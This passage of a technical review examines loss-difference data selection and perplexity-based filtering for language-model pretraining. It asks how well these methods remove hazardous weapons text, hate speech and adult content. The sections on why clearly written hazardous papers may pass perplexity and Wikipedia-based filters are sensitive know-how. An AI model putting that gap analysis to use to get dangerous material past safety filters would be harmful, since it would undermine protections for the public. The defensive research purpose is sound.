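| Random | 70% |
| High loss under the current model | 65% |
| Low loss under the holdout model | 48% |
| Difference of the two | 72% |

Selecting examples by either loss alone worked worse than selecting them at random. The two text datasets were small classification tasks. On the first, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, RHO-LOSS reached 75% accuracy after 3 passes over the data, while random selection took 34 passes. On the second, classifying sentiment, RHO-LOSS reached 90% after 3 passes, while random selection took 6. None of these experiments involved pretraining a language model.

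### Pretraining results and the cost of selection

Fan and Jaggi (2023), in *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining*, tried to get the benefit without scoring text with the large model at every step. They trained a small model of 82 million parameters and saved one copy early in training and another late. A text's score was the early copy's loss minus the late copy's, which is high if the model learned a lot about that kind of text in between. They then trained a 124-million-parameter model on a billion-token sample of seven sources. In the best setting, this larger model started with the top-scoring half of each source, and the rest was gradually added.

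Average log-perplexity fell only from 3.810 to 3.794, which lowers perplexity by about 1.6%. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 22.9% to as much as 26.9%, but it rose by the same amount when Fan and Jaggi reversed the order and began with the lowest-scoring text. They suggest this means the text most useful for perplexity may not be the text with the most factual knowledge. But the rise in accuracy is probably noise, since guessing gives 25%.

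In their other experiment, they ranked all seven sources together, and subtracting one loss from the other fell far short of removing the effect of genre. Most of the top-scoring text came from Wikipedia and general web pages, while most text from GitHub and the programming site Stack Exchange fell in the lowest quarter. Predictions improved on web pages, books and Wikipedia but got worse on arXiv, GitHub and Stack Exchange.

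In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) tested RHO-LOSS itself at pretraining, with a fixed amount of computing time. They trained versions of BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, for the equivalent of 6, 12 or 24 hours on one graphics card. They counted the time spent running the main model over each large batch to decide which examples to keep, but not the time spent training the holdout model or scoring the corpus with it, because a developer can reuse those scores.

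On these terms RHO-LOSS gave no benefit. Choosing examples left less time for training on them. After 24 hours, the validation loss was 2.16 with RHO-LOSS and 2.10 with ordinary training. On GLUE, the set of language tasks that Marion and colleagues also used, RHO-LOSS scored 75.7, 76.5 and 77.8 for the three budgets, and ordinary training scored 77.1, 77.8 and 78.3.

Kaddour and colleagues also ran a 12-hour version that didn't count the time spent on selection, so both models took the same number of training steps. In real time, this run lasted about 5.3 times as long as normal training. Validation loss was slightly better than with normal training, at 2.19 compared with 2.21, but the GLUE score was still lower, at 77.2 compared with 77.8. The time spent on selection was therefore not the method's only problem. One plausible reason for the weak results is that web text, unlike Clothing-1M,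 has no labels that could be wrong, so the method has less noise to avoid.

### Fixed scores and a chosen target

Most of that computation comes from comparing against a model that keeps changing. If both scoring models are fixed, a developer can score the whole corpus once, on many machines in parallel, and reuse the results. In *CoLoR-Filter*, Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with two 150-million-parameter models. They trained one on general web text, then trained a copy of it further on a small sample of the text they wanted. The score is the first model's loss minus the second's.

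One experiment targeted books, represented by 25 million tokens. Another targeted eight question-answering tasks, represented by 7.4 million tokens of questions with their correct answers. At the most aggressive settings, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on the selected web text matched one trained on 25 billion random tokens while using 25 times less data for books and 11 times less for the tasks.

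Brandfonbrener and colleagues calculated the total compute for a milder setting, which kept one piece of text in 16. Their unit is one pass of the small model over a billion tokens. For books, training the first scoring model took about 9 units, scoring the candidates took 48 and training the final model took 25, for a total of 82. Training on random text took 412.5 units, about five times as much. For the question-answering tasks, the ratio was about 2.7. Scoring with the second model alone would have taken less compute, but it selected worse data.

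These results are good evidence that a two-model score can find text of a chosen kind in a large web corpus, even with small models. It is less clear how well they carry over to general training, since the developers measured success mostly on the targets they had selected for. The method also scores each text separately, so it can select many near-duplicates.

### Scoring single tokens

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied the same subtraction to tokens. They first trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and tracked the loss on individual tokens. The loss stayed low for about 51% of tokens and high for 11%. It fell clearly for only 26% and rose for the remaining 12%. Much of the training therefore went into tokens that the model already knew or could not learn.

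Their method trains a reference model on good examples of the desired text and computes an excess loss for each token $t_i$:

$$L_\theta(t_i) - L_{\text{ref}}(t_i)$$

Here $L_\theta$ is the loss of the model being trained. The model still takes the whole text as input, but it learns to predict only the tokens with the highest excess loss. These are the top 60% of tokens for the smaller model and the top 70% for the larger, 7-billion-parameter model.

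Lin and colleagues took both models after general pretraining and trained them further on the mathematical pages, with and without token selection. Selection raised the smaller model's average score on nine mathematical tasks from 21.6% to 38.1%, and the larger model's from 55.8% to 66.2%. In a separate run on 80 billion tokens of general text and code, selection raised the average over 15 tasks by 6.8 points.

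It is hard to say how much of this gain comes from the subtraction. The mathematical reference model had trained on half a billion tokens of curated problems and synthetic text from GPT models, which the ordinary runs had no access to, even indirectly. Lin and colleagues also tried a reference model trained only on the same web pages, choosing tokens by that model's own loss and uncertainty. The gain was then 3.3 points over six tasks. The curated text was probably responsible for much of the larger gain, though the two results aren't strictly comparable because the scoring rule also changed.

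A later test in *ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) fits this reading. It used the Rho-1 method to pretrain a 124-million-parameter model from scratch. The model averaged 38.53% on nine tasks, compared with 38.52% for ordinary training, and took 17.91 hours to reach a validation loss that ordinary training reached in 5.33. This was not a test of Rho-1 at its best, because Bal and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used an ordinary reference model trained on the same mixture of text. But it does suggest that Rho-1 offers little unless the reference model is trained on specially chosen text. Their own method, which needs no reference model, was also slower than ordinary training, at 9.9 to 11.7 hours.

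More recent work has moved toward fine-tuning, where datasets are smaller and the extra scoring is less of a burden. *ssToken* (2025) reports that selecting tokens with a reference model has substantially improved fine-tuning, but calls for more practical versions. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) uses what a model can learn from examples in its prompt to estimate how much each training example would reduce the holdout loss.

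### The score as a test for harmful text

For removing harmful text, the interesting question is what the difference between two losses says about a document. Let $P_h(d)$ be the probability that a harm-trained model gives to the whole of document $d$, and $P_g(d)$ the probability under a general model. A loss is an average over $n$ tokens, so multiplying it by $n$ gives the total, and

$$n\,\bigl(L_g(d) - L_h(d)\bigr) = \log \frac{P_h(d)}{P_g(d)}$$

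The right side is the log of a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the document is as harmful text than as general text. Suppose for now that the general model represents harmless text only, and that a fraction $\pi$ of the corpus is harmful. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that this document is harmful:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid d)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid d)} = \log \frac{P_h(d)}{P_g(d)} + \log \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

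If both models were exact, flagging every document whose log-odds are above zero would make the fewest errors possible for a classifier that sees only the text. A developer who wanted to miss fewer hazardous documents could lower the threshold and still get the highest recall possible for that rate of false alarms. Moore and Lewis give essentially the same argument for their score, but they use a model of the whole corpus in place of the harmless one, which changes the threshold but not the ranking.

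Real models are not exact, and their small errors add up over a long document. If the nerve-agent instructions in the example are 1,000 tokens long, their score of 0.7 per token adds up to 700, which implies far more certainty than the models can justify. An error of only 0.02 per token would add up to 20, changing the odds by a factor of nearly 500 million. If one document in a thousand is harmful, the prior contributes only about −6.9 to the log-odds, far too little to correct that error. So a developer can use the score to rank documents but shouldn't read it as a probability, and has to set the threshold using documents already known to be harmful or harmless.

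Errors that both models share cancel, so it helps to make the models as alike as possible. If the harm-trained model were simply larger, it would predict nearly everything better, and ordinary documents would look harmful. Moore and Lewis gave their two models the same vocabulary and about the same amount of training text. Starting both from the same pretrained model, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues did, serves the same purpose. But matching the models doesn't help if the harmful training sample is unrepresentative. A model trained on a few hundred documents about nerve agents learns their topic and style along with whatever makes them dangerous, so it will also predict harmless text on the same topic better.

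Dividing the total by length gives the difference of average losses again and makes the ranking less sensitive to some of these errors. If one model is worse by a constant amount per token, the totals of long documents shift more than those of short ones, but the averages all shift equally and keep their order. In a sample of 1,000 Gigaword sentences, Moore and Lewis found a correlation of −0.92 between the total log-ratio and sentence length, and 0.04 after dividing by length. Few of the sentences resembled parliamentary debate, so nearly every additional word lowered the total, and very short sentences filled the top of the ranking. Selecting by the total was not significantly better than selecting at random.

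Dividing by length also discards information about the amount of evidence. Suppose a 20-token document and a 1,000-token document both average +0.3 per token. Their totals are 6 and 300, so with a prior of −6.9 the exact rule would pass the first and flag the second. A single cut-off on the average would treat them the same, so it is never quite the ideal rule when documents differ in length.

The same method can remove unwanted data instead of selecting useful data. A developer still ranks the corpus by general loss minus target loss, but uses harmful text as the target and discards the top-ranked text instead of keeping it. In the example, this removes the nerve-agent instructions and keeps the cookie notice and the poem. Anthropic's canary model relies on the same comparison.

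The same calculation can select relevant text or remove hazardous text, but mistakes have different consequences in each case. Moore and Lewis say they don't care about classification accuracy, only about the quality of the resulting model. They could miss most of the relevant sentences in Gigaword as long as the ones they kept were good. Brandfonbrener and colleagues sometimes kept only one piece of text in 64. This kind of selection can succeed with high precision and very low recall. A hazard filter with the same recall would leave most of the hazardous documents in the corpus, and none of these experiments measured how much relevant text was left below the cut-off.

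## Whether pruning for quality also removes hazardous text

Low-perplexity pruning discards text that is easy to predict, whatever its subject. It might still remove hazardous technical text by accident, because it removes so much technical text of every kind. If this side effect were large, developers who prune for quality would already be getting some protection.

### What pruning does to scientific text

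As mentioned earlier, keeping the hardest half of the Pile cut the shares of PubMed Central, arXiv and GitHub by at least a factor of three. Ankner and colleagues also found that the shares of two collections of general web pages, Pile-CC and OpenWebText2, nearly doubled. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, give the original shares by bytes, and applying those ratios to them gives a rough picture of the pruned corpus:

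| Source | Share before pruning | Approximate share after |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central | 14.4% | 4.8% or less |
| arXiv | 9.0% | 3.0% or less |
| GitHub | 7.6% | 2.5% or less |
| Pile-CC | 18.1% | Nearly 36% |
| OpenWebText2 | 10.0% | Nearly 20% |

Dolma shifted in the same direction, but less strongly, when Ankner and colleagues kept its middle half. The side effect therefore depends on the corpus and on which band the developer keeps.

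### Why scientific prose scores as easy

Gao and colleagues trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models: one on the Pile, one on unfiltered English pages from Common Crawl, and one on CC-100, a web corpus filtered by similarity to Wikipedia. They measured loss in bits per byte, which is the total loss divided by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens.

| Text being predicted | Pile model | Common Crawl model | CC-100 model |
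|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central | 0.63 | 0.91 | 1.13 |
| arXiv | 0.79 | 1.26 | 1.82 |
| GitHub | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.65 |
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.09 |

The Pile model needed 37% fewer bits for biomedical papers than for web pages, partly because PubMed Central makes up a seventh of the Pile. But the Common Crawl model, which was trained on web pages, also predicted biomedical papers better than web pages. Some of the predictability must therefore come from the papers' formulaic prose.

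Tokenization probably adds to the effect. A tokenizer breaks an unusual technical word into several fragments, and the later ones are almost fully predictable from the first few. Each fragment counts as a full token in the average, which lowers the document's perplexity. Gao and colleagues found that arXiv and GitHub have some of the shortest tokens in the Pile, so these sources should look even easier by perplexity than they do in the table.

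Pruning by reference-model likelihood does not depend on whether the content is dangerous. A protocol for growing a harmless virus and one for growing a lethal virus can share nearly all their phrasing.

### The size of the side effect

Suppose a corpus has 10 million documents of equal length. One million are biomedical papers, and 1,000 of those are hazardous. The developer keeps the hardest 5 million documents, and the biomedical share falls from 10% to 3.3%. That leaves about 167,000 biomedical papers, a sixth of the original number. If hazardous papers score like other biomedical papers, about 167 of them remain.

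As a hazard filter, this pruning has a recall of 83% but a precision of only 0.017%, because just 833 of the 5 million documents the developer discarded were hazardous. Pruning removed hazardous and harmless biomedical papers at the same rate, so one in a thousand of the remaining biomedical papers is hazardous, the same proportion as before. Discarding five of every six biomedical papers at random would have worked just as well.

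The final model's exposure to hazardous text also falls by less than the document count suggests. Developers normally train for the same number of tokens with or without pruning, so the documents that remain take up a larger share of the training run. If $k$ is the fraction of hazardous documents that pruning keeps and $r$ is the selection rate, then

$$\frac{\text{exposure with pruning}}{\text{exposure without pruning}} = \frac{k}{r}$$

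In the example, this ratio is (1/6) / (1/2), or one third, so the model still trains on a third as much hazardous text as it would have without pruning.

A fact is more likely to survive pruning than any one document that contains it, because other documents may contain it too. If ten papers describe a technique and each has an independent one-in-six chance of staying, the chance that at least one stays is $1 - (5/6)^{10}$, or about 84%. The benchmark results also suggest caution about relying on pruning to remove knowledge. The world-knowledge scores of Ankner and colleagues' models rose after pruning, and that category includes two sets of school science questions. These tests are far from weapons knowledge, but they show that a model can answer more factual questions correctly even after most scientific papers are removed from its training data.

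### Hazardous documents may be harder to predict

The calculation assumes that hazardous papers are as predictable as harmless ones, and they may not be. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, scored the abstracts of more than 2 million papers with five language models. They used only papers published after each model's training data ended, so no model could have memorized them. A panel of 11 scientists nominated papers they found surprising or unsurprising. With Llama-3-8B, one of the five models, the surprising papers had a mean perplexity of 13.20 and the unsurprising ones 9.14. Research articles in general averaged 9.15 and review articles 8.97.

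Papers with higher perplexity were also less likely to have funding from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research, and more likely to have it from DARPA, the US military's agency for speculative research. Routine biomedical work, such as an ordinary influenza review, therefore probably has low perplexity compared with other scientific papers. A paper that combines methods from distant fields to make a pathogen more dangerous might have much higher perplexity. Pruning that removes low-perplexity text could then discard the review and keep the dangerous paper.

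This evidence is indirect, because Zhang and Evans did not label any papers as hazardous and compared papers only with one another. A paper that is harder to predict than most papers can still be easier to predict than the average web page, in which case pruning would discard it.

They also scored only abstracts, where a few odd words affect perplexity more than they would in a full paper. In one abstract, the model gave the first fragment of "distortions-sensitive" a probability of about 2 in a million, a loss of 13.1 nats. That token alone would raise perplexity by about 12% in a 100-token abstract with an otherwise average loss, but by about 0.2% in a 5,000-token paper.

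Hazardous text can also be hard to predict for mundane reasons, such as scanning errors in an old weapons manual or abbreviations in private notes. If pruning keeps 60% of the 1,000 hazardous documents in the example but only a sixth of the other biomedical papers, the hazardous share of the biomedical text rises from 0.1% to about 0.36%. Exposure is 0.6 / 0.5, or 1.2 times what it was, so the model trains on 20% more hazardous text. Exposure is unchanged at $k = r$ and rises whenever pruning keeps a larger fraction of the hazardous documents than of the whole corpus.

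Some refinements of the method could push $k$ upward. When texts are about equally informative, Kim and Baek give priority to those with infrequent terms. They report that this produces better models than using perplexity alone, so developers have a reason to copy it. A document full of names of rare strains and reagents is the kind this rule favors.

### How to find out

No published study appears to have used WMDP, or any similar test of hazardous knowledge, to evaluate a model trained on perplexity-pruned data. Neither Ankner and colleagues nor Marion and colleagues included such a test. One of the 33 tasks that Ankner and colleagues used asks about medical documents, but it supplies the document with the question, so it measures reading more than knowledge. Ankner and colleagues leave to future work how pruning affects skills related to the heavily pruned sources.

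The easiest useful measurement would not require training a new final model. Experts would collect hazardous documents and a matched set of benign look-alikes, score both sets with an ordinary reference model, and count how many of each fall in the band that pruning keeps. The counts would give $k$ directly and show whether pruning keeps the two sets at different rates.

A fuller experiment would train three models for the same number of tokens. The first would use the unpruned corpus and the second the pruned corpus. For the third, the developer would discard documents at random within each source until each source's share of the corpus matched its share of the pruned corpus. If the second and third models had the same WMDP score, any drop from the first model's score would probably be due to the loss of scientific text in general. If the second scored lower than the third on WMDP but just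 as well on ordinary biology, the effect of pruning would be more selective.

An ordinary corpus should contain enough relevant text for such an experiment to work. *ICCU* (2026), which presents a method for making models withhold chosen knowledge, notes that the hazardous knowledge in WMDP overlaps substantially with ordinary pretraining text, so researchers don't have to teach a model that knowledge first.

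### Filters that keep text resembling Wikipedia

A clean-text filter discards the documents that its reference model predicts worst. Jansen and colleagues describe this as an increasingly popular way to catch poor-quality documents, particularly hate speech and adult content, but the evidence that it catches hate speech is weak.

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, sorted 5.8 million Common Crawl pages into three equal groups by perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. They then looked for sexual content with a list of terms, and for hate speech with another list and two classifiers, HateSonar and DELIMIT. The last column below, calculated from their percentages, gives the share of all flagged pages that a developer would remove by discarding the highest-perplexity third.

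| Pages flagged for | All pages | Lowest-perplexity third | Highest-perplexity third | Flagged pages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more sexual terms | 0.73% | 0.08% | 1.98% | 90% |
| 3 or more sexual terms | 1.36% | 0.42% | 3.11% | 76% |
| 3 or more hate terms | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% | 43% |
| Hate speech (HateSonar) | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% | 42% |
| Hate speech (DELIMIT) | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% | 36% |

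Discarding a third of the pages at random would remove 33% of the flagged ones, so for hate speech the filter was little better than chance. The detectors make mistakes, and some pages that DELIMIT flagged were violent pornography, but all three hate-speech measures roughly agree. A likely explanation is that pornographic spam often consists of strings of search keywords, which look nothing like an encyclopedia, whereas much hateful writing is in ordinary sentences. HateSonar, for example, flagged debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories.

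*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes a large multilingual corpus whose perplexity filter, based on Wikipedia, was meant to remove text that isn't natural language, not harmful text. Native speakers set lenient cut-offs for each language to keep the corpus diverse. A separate filter removed pages with too many pornographic words, about 1% of the documents in each language. Its word lists left out insults and any word with a medical or scientific use. A paper on nerve agents would easily pass the word filter, and if it was clearly written, it would probably pass the perplexity filter too.

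The scoring models are also too simple to recognize hazard. Wenzek and colleagues and the ROOTS team both used 5-gram models. With only four tokens of context, such a model can detect an odd phrase but not what a procedure is for. If someone replaced a harmless bacterium's name with a dangerous one's throughout a protocol, only the scores of the name and the few tokens after it would change. Wikipedia also covers viruses, toxins and chemical reactions at length, so many of the relevant names and phrases are in the reference model's training text.

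Stricter cut-offs would remove more technical text, still without regard to hazard. In some experiments, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used a Wikipedia-based score to keep only a quarter or a half of C4, a cleaned web corpus. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the model trained on CC-100 needed 6% more bits to encode web pages than the one trained on unfiltered Common Crawl, 24% more for biomedical papers and 44% more for arXiv. They suspect that the perplexity filter removed too much text unlike Wikipedia, but didn't test this. A strict filter of this kind might therefore remove a hazardous laboratory protocol because of its jargon, along with thousands of harmless protocols. An equally hazardous overview in clear, encyclopedic prose would probably pass, and more easily than a student's forum question about the same subject.

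## Scoring documents by their likeness to toxic or adult text

A filter built on Wikipedia removes harmful pages only if they look unlike an encyclopedia. Two groups took a more direct approach and scored pages by their resemblance to harmful text. In 2021, researchers at the AI company Cohere ranked web pages by how naturally a hateful sentence would follow them. In 2022, Jansen and colleagues at the University of Mannheim trained a model on pornographic pages and flagged pages that the model predicted well. Neither group worked on technical hazards, but both used early versions of the approach Anthropic later tried on weapons text.

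### From classifiers to an n-gram model

Jansen and colleagues wanted to label harmful pages in OSCAR, a multilingual corpus extracted from Common Crawl. They began with ordinary classifiers trained on 79,654 tweets, about half of them hate speech or cyberbullying. The best reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless text) of 92% on tweets. Two of the classifiers flagged 78.7% and 74.8% of the documents in a 1 GB sample of OSCAR, although OSCAR's own labels marked only 23 documents in that sample as harmful.

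Tweets are short and don't look much like web pages, so the group retrained the faster classifier on 3,292 OSCAR pages labeled as adult and 3,420 harmless documents from the Pile. It scored 91% on its test set but still flagged 65.4% of OSCAR. A likely reason is that the harmless examples came only from parts of the Pile that are not web crawls, such as Wikipedia, YouTube subtitles and emails from the company Enron. Since every adult example was a web page, the classifier could do well on the test set just by recognizing web pages, which make up all of OSCAR.

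A model trained only on harmful text has no harmless examples from which to learn this shortcut. Jansen and colleagues used the same kind of n-gram model as the Wikipedia filters, smoothed so that word combinations absent from the training text still get some probability. They trained one version on a small set of adult pages to test the idea and another on a larger set. Each version classifies documents as harmful if their perplexity is below a threshold. They tried a range of thresholds for each version on a validation set and kept the one with the best macro F1.

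| | Small version | Large version |
|---|---|---|
| Adult training documents | 2,634 | 23,702 |
| Size of training text | 14 MB | 136 MB |
| Best perplexity threshold | 2,906 | 13.51 |
| Macro F1 on validation set | 78.40% | 99.97% |

On a separate test set, the large version scored 99% with the threshold of 13.51, and 98% and 94% with stricter thresholds of 5.31 and 4.22. The three thresholds flagged 1.01%, 0.79% and 0.49% of the OSCAR sample, while the classifiers flagged 65 to 79%.

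The n-gram model was also much faster, taking about 50 seconds per gigabyte, compared with about six and a half hours for DistilBERT, a small neural network and one of the tweet-trained classifiers. At those speeds, labeling the 3.2 TB of English text in OSCAR would take about 44 hours with the n-gram model and 2.4 years with DistilBERT.

Jansen and colleagues consider it realistic that 1% of pages are harmful. That figure falls between the two estimates of sexual content, 0.73% and 1.36%, that Luccioni and Viviano obtained by counting words. But flagging a realistic share of pages doesn't show that a filter has flagged the right ones.

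### What the filter found in a new file

To check the large version, Jansen and colleagues compared its output with OSCAR's existing labels on two files of about 1 GB each. They had drawn some of their training documents from the first file and none from the second. They report these counts:

| File | Documents | True positives | True negatives | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
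| Used for training | 119,325 | 28 | 118,110 | 0 | 1,187 |
| New | 119,280 | 4 | 118,024 | 27 | 1,225 |

The table's last two column headings appear to be swapped. The documents a filter flags are its true positives plus its false positives. As labeled, the table implies that the filter flagged only 28 documents in the first file, or 0.02%, which contradicts the stated 1.01%. Adding the 1,187 "false negatives" gives 1,215 documents, or 1.02%, which matches the stated rate apart from rounding. Jansen and colleagues also describe the "false negatives" as harmful text that the model found and OSCAR had not labeled, which would make them false positives when measured against OSCAR's labels.

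With the headings swapped, the filter caught all 28 labeled documents in the file used for training but only 4 of the 31 in the new file, a recall of 13%. The perfect result on the training file means little, because the model had probably trained on those 28 documents. With only 31 labeled documents in the new file, the true recall on new text could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 29%, but even 29% is far below the recall expected from an F1 of 99%.

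Jansen and colleagues acknowledge this drop. They took their training pages from the first 900 English files, and suggest that the adult pages in later files may be of different kinds. They propose training instead on all the adult-labeled text in the corpus, which is 2.6 GB for English.

The 1,225 unlabeled documents that the filter flagged in the new file are harder to judge. The adult labels come from UT1, a blocklist of website addresses (*Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family*, 2024), so a pornographic page on an unlisted site has no label. Jansen and colleagues treat these documents as adult content that the blocklist missed, but they don't report that anyone read them. The filter's precision on this file could be anywhere from 0.3%, if all of them are harmless, to 100%, if all are adult pages.

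### Why the test score may be too high

Most of the adult test documents had a perplexity below 4.22, which is surprisingly low for an n-gram model on unfamiliar text. As a loose comparison, the French filter in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* discards passages with a perplexity below 10.

It is just as odd that the best threshold fell by a factor of 215 between the two versions, when the training text grew only about ninefold. More data usually lowers an n-gram model's perplexity, but by far less than that.

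One possible explanation, which nobody has checked, is that the test set contained copies or near copies of training documents. Spam sites often reuse a template across thousands of pages. If some of those pages went into the training set and others into the test set, long stretches of the test text would have appeared word for word in training. A larger training set would contain copies of more test documents, which would explain the sudden fall in perplexity. A file from another part of the corpus would share fewer templates with the training set, which would explain why the filter caught only 4 of 31.

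OSCAR contains duplicates. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which describes the release that Jansen and colleagues used, lists a deduplicated English corpus separately. Jansen and colleagues do not mention removing duplicates before dividing their data. However, overlap does not obviously explain why the filter flagged as many unlabeled pages in the new file as in the old one. Those unlabeled pages could be copies of adult templates on unlisted sites, or boilerplate that also appears on adult sites.

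The makeup of the test set is a separate problem. If $E$ is the total number of errors of both kinds, then

$$F_1^{\text{harmful}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + E}, \qquad F_1^{\text{harmless}} = \frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN + E}$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless documents labeled correctly. The first score can exceed the second only if $TP$ is larger than $TN$. At the threshold of 4.22 the scores were 95% and 93%, so adult pages must have made up more than half of the test set. (Jansen and colleagues give the ratio as 63 to 37 in favor of harmless text, which may be another reversal.) A high F1 on such a set says little about precision in a corpus where perhaps one page in a hundred is harmful.

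The harmless test documents also came from the Pile's non-web sources, like the documents that had probably misled the classifier. The 99% therefore measures how well the model distinguishes adult web pages, some of which it may have seen, from encyclopedia articles and office email, not from other web pages.

### Scoring a phrase instead of the document

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, had already found a way to use likelihood without collecting any harmful training text. Their method relies on trigger phrases, short statements written by the researchers to represent the views they want to remove. One was "Antifa is anti-American", and others made racist or anti-immigrant claims. The procedure has five steps:

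1. Train a language model on unfiltered web text. Theirs had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 366 GB.
2. Take an excerpt from the beginning of each document.
3. Append a trigger phrase, keeping the whole sequence within 384 tokens.
4. Compute the log-probability that the model gives to the phrase, given the excerpt.
5. Repeat this for every phrase, and discard the document if its highest score exceeds a threshold.

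A racist slogan is much more likely to follow a white-supremacist essay than a recipe, and a general model can predict this because it was trained on both kinds of page.

The document's own loss never enters the score, so a cookie notice can't look harmful merely because it is easy to predict. In fact, with a single phrase the method amounts to a likelihood-ratio score. For a phrase $t$ and a document $d$, Bayes' rule gives

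$$\log P(t \mid d) - \log P(t) = \log P(d \mid t) - \log P(d)$$

The term $\log P(t)$ is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect the ranking. For an ideal model, ranking documents by $\log P(t \mid d)$ is therefore the same as ranking them by how much conditioning on the phrase raises their log-probability.

This equivalence does not hold when a developer uses several phrases and takes the highest score. A common phrase will score high after almost any document, so it will account for most of the removals. Subtracting $\log P(t)$ for each phrase would correct for this, but Ngo and colleagues compare the uncorrected scores.

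They set the threshold at −4.0. This is presumably an average per token, which would mean that the model assigned a typical token of the phrase a probability of about 1.8%. If it were the total for the whole phrase, the model would have to assign that exact phrase a probability of about 1 in 55, which is hard to believe for any ordinary page.

Ngo and colleagues also tried scorers with 128 million and 355 million parameters to save computation, but these did not reliably find text related to the phrases. A 125-million-parameter reference model was enough for low-perplexity pruning, though. Detecting whether an unfamiliar page shares the opinion in a phrase may require a larger model than measuring whether text is easy to predict.

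Phrases about politics brought up more harmful text than phrases about sexism or homophobia, perhaps because the training corpus contained so much news. The group also tried generating phrases automatically with a method for attacking language models, but this produced near-gibberish, and appending it to documents did not bring up harmful text.

### What people found in the flagged pages

Eleven of the company's employees read a sample of the ranked documents and sorted them into harmful text (identity-based hate speech, propaganda or misinformation), expository text about sensitive topics, counterspeech that argues against harmful views, harmless text, and text they couldn't read. The last column below is calculated from their percentages and assumes that the flagged group was the top tenth of the corpus, as the description of the ranking suggests.

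| Kind of text | Share of flagged documents | Share of kept documents | Share of this kind that was flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.43% | 0.66% | 61% |
| Expository or counterspeech | 5.86% | 0.80% | 45% |
| Harmless | 83.16% | 92.66% | 9% |
| Unreadable or not in English | 1.55% | 5.88% | 3% |

The score helps identify harmful documents, since a flagged document was 14 times as likely to be harmful as a kept one. As a filter, though, it would have a precision of 9%, a recall of about 61% and an F1 of 0.16. It would also discard nearly half of the pages that explain or oppose racism, an early example of the problem of removing benign text because it resembles harmful text.

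Ngo and colleagues used a stricter cut-off to filter their corpus. They first removed pages containing words from a blocklist, then applied a threshold of −4.0, and the two steps together shrank the corpus by 3.7%. They don't report human labels for the pages removed at this threshold. A stricter cut-off normally improves precision and lowers recall, so the filter probably caught less than 61% of the harmful pages.

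They print a dozen of the pages that the Antifa phrase removed. Several are partisan rants. Others include a newspaper's rules for reader comments, a post arguing that a flu outbreak would prove mild, and a remark that picking morals from religion is like picking food from the trash. The scorer seems to have flagged places where people argue about politics as well as the views it was meant to find.

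### Effects on the trained models

Ngo and colleagues then trained models of 355 million parameters on different versions of the corpus. They had each model write 5,000 continuations of prompts from a standard toxicity test and rated the continuations with Perspective, a toxicity classifier. They also measured accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and perplexity on lm1b, a collection of news sentences.

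| Training text | Maximum toxicity | LAMBADA accuracy | lm1b perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.93 | 67.99% | 41.26 |
| Blocklist only | 0.88 | 62.19% | 46.68 |
| Blocklist and all trigger phrases | 0.78 | 67.54% | 43.49 |
| Blocklist only, then further training on the fully filtered text | 0.80 | 61.89% | 47.65 |

The fall in toxicity is probably real. Four more models, each trained on text filtered with a single phrase, scored between 0.75 and 0.84, all below the blocklist-only model. The result is also not circular, because Perspective was not used to choose which pages to remove. Perspective rated most of the removed pages as more likely harmless than toxic, yet removing them lowered its toxicity scores for the models' output.

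The benchmark results are harder to accept. Both filtered corpora went through the blocklist, and the one with the better results then had more pages removed. Removing more pages seems unlikely to restore more than five points of LAMBADA accuracy, so some other difference between the training runs may be responsible. A single phrase also produced lower toxicity than all the phrases together (0.75 compared with 0.78), so differences of a few hundredths are probably noise.

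Ngo and colleagues suggest that filtered models do worse partly because the benchmarks contain offensive text, and they found blocklisted words in 2.3% of the lm1b test examples. But their follow-up with 128-million-parameter models doesn't support this explanation. On the full lm1b test, the model trained on blocklist-filtered text had a perplexity 10% higher than the model trained on unfiltered text, and the difference was still 10% after they removed the test examples with blocklisted words.

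The method in the last row of the table is of practical interest because it doesn't require training a new model from scratch. Ngo and colleagues trained the blocklist-only model for another 30,000 steps on the filtered text, and toxicity fell almost as far as with full retraining. When they filtered the text using only the phrase asserting racial inferiority, toxicity did not fall.

### Later use of harm-trained scores

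The n-gram score of Jansen and colleagues went into general use in January 2023, when the OSCAR project's *OSCAR 23.01 Release* announced this kind of adult-content detection as a new feature. The corpus keeps flagged documents, records each document's perplexity under the harm-trained reference model, and lets users choose the cut-off. The sample record in the project's *OSCAR Quickstart* has a score of about 4,063, far from any threshold that Jansen and colleagues considered for the large version.

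At least two language-model projects have used the score. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* describes applying it to 60 Common Crawl snapshots and discarding every document with a perplexity below 5. The paper gives no separate figure for what this filter removed. All the filters together removed 96.94% of documents on average, and the effect of this one can't be separated out from that total.

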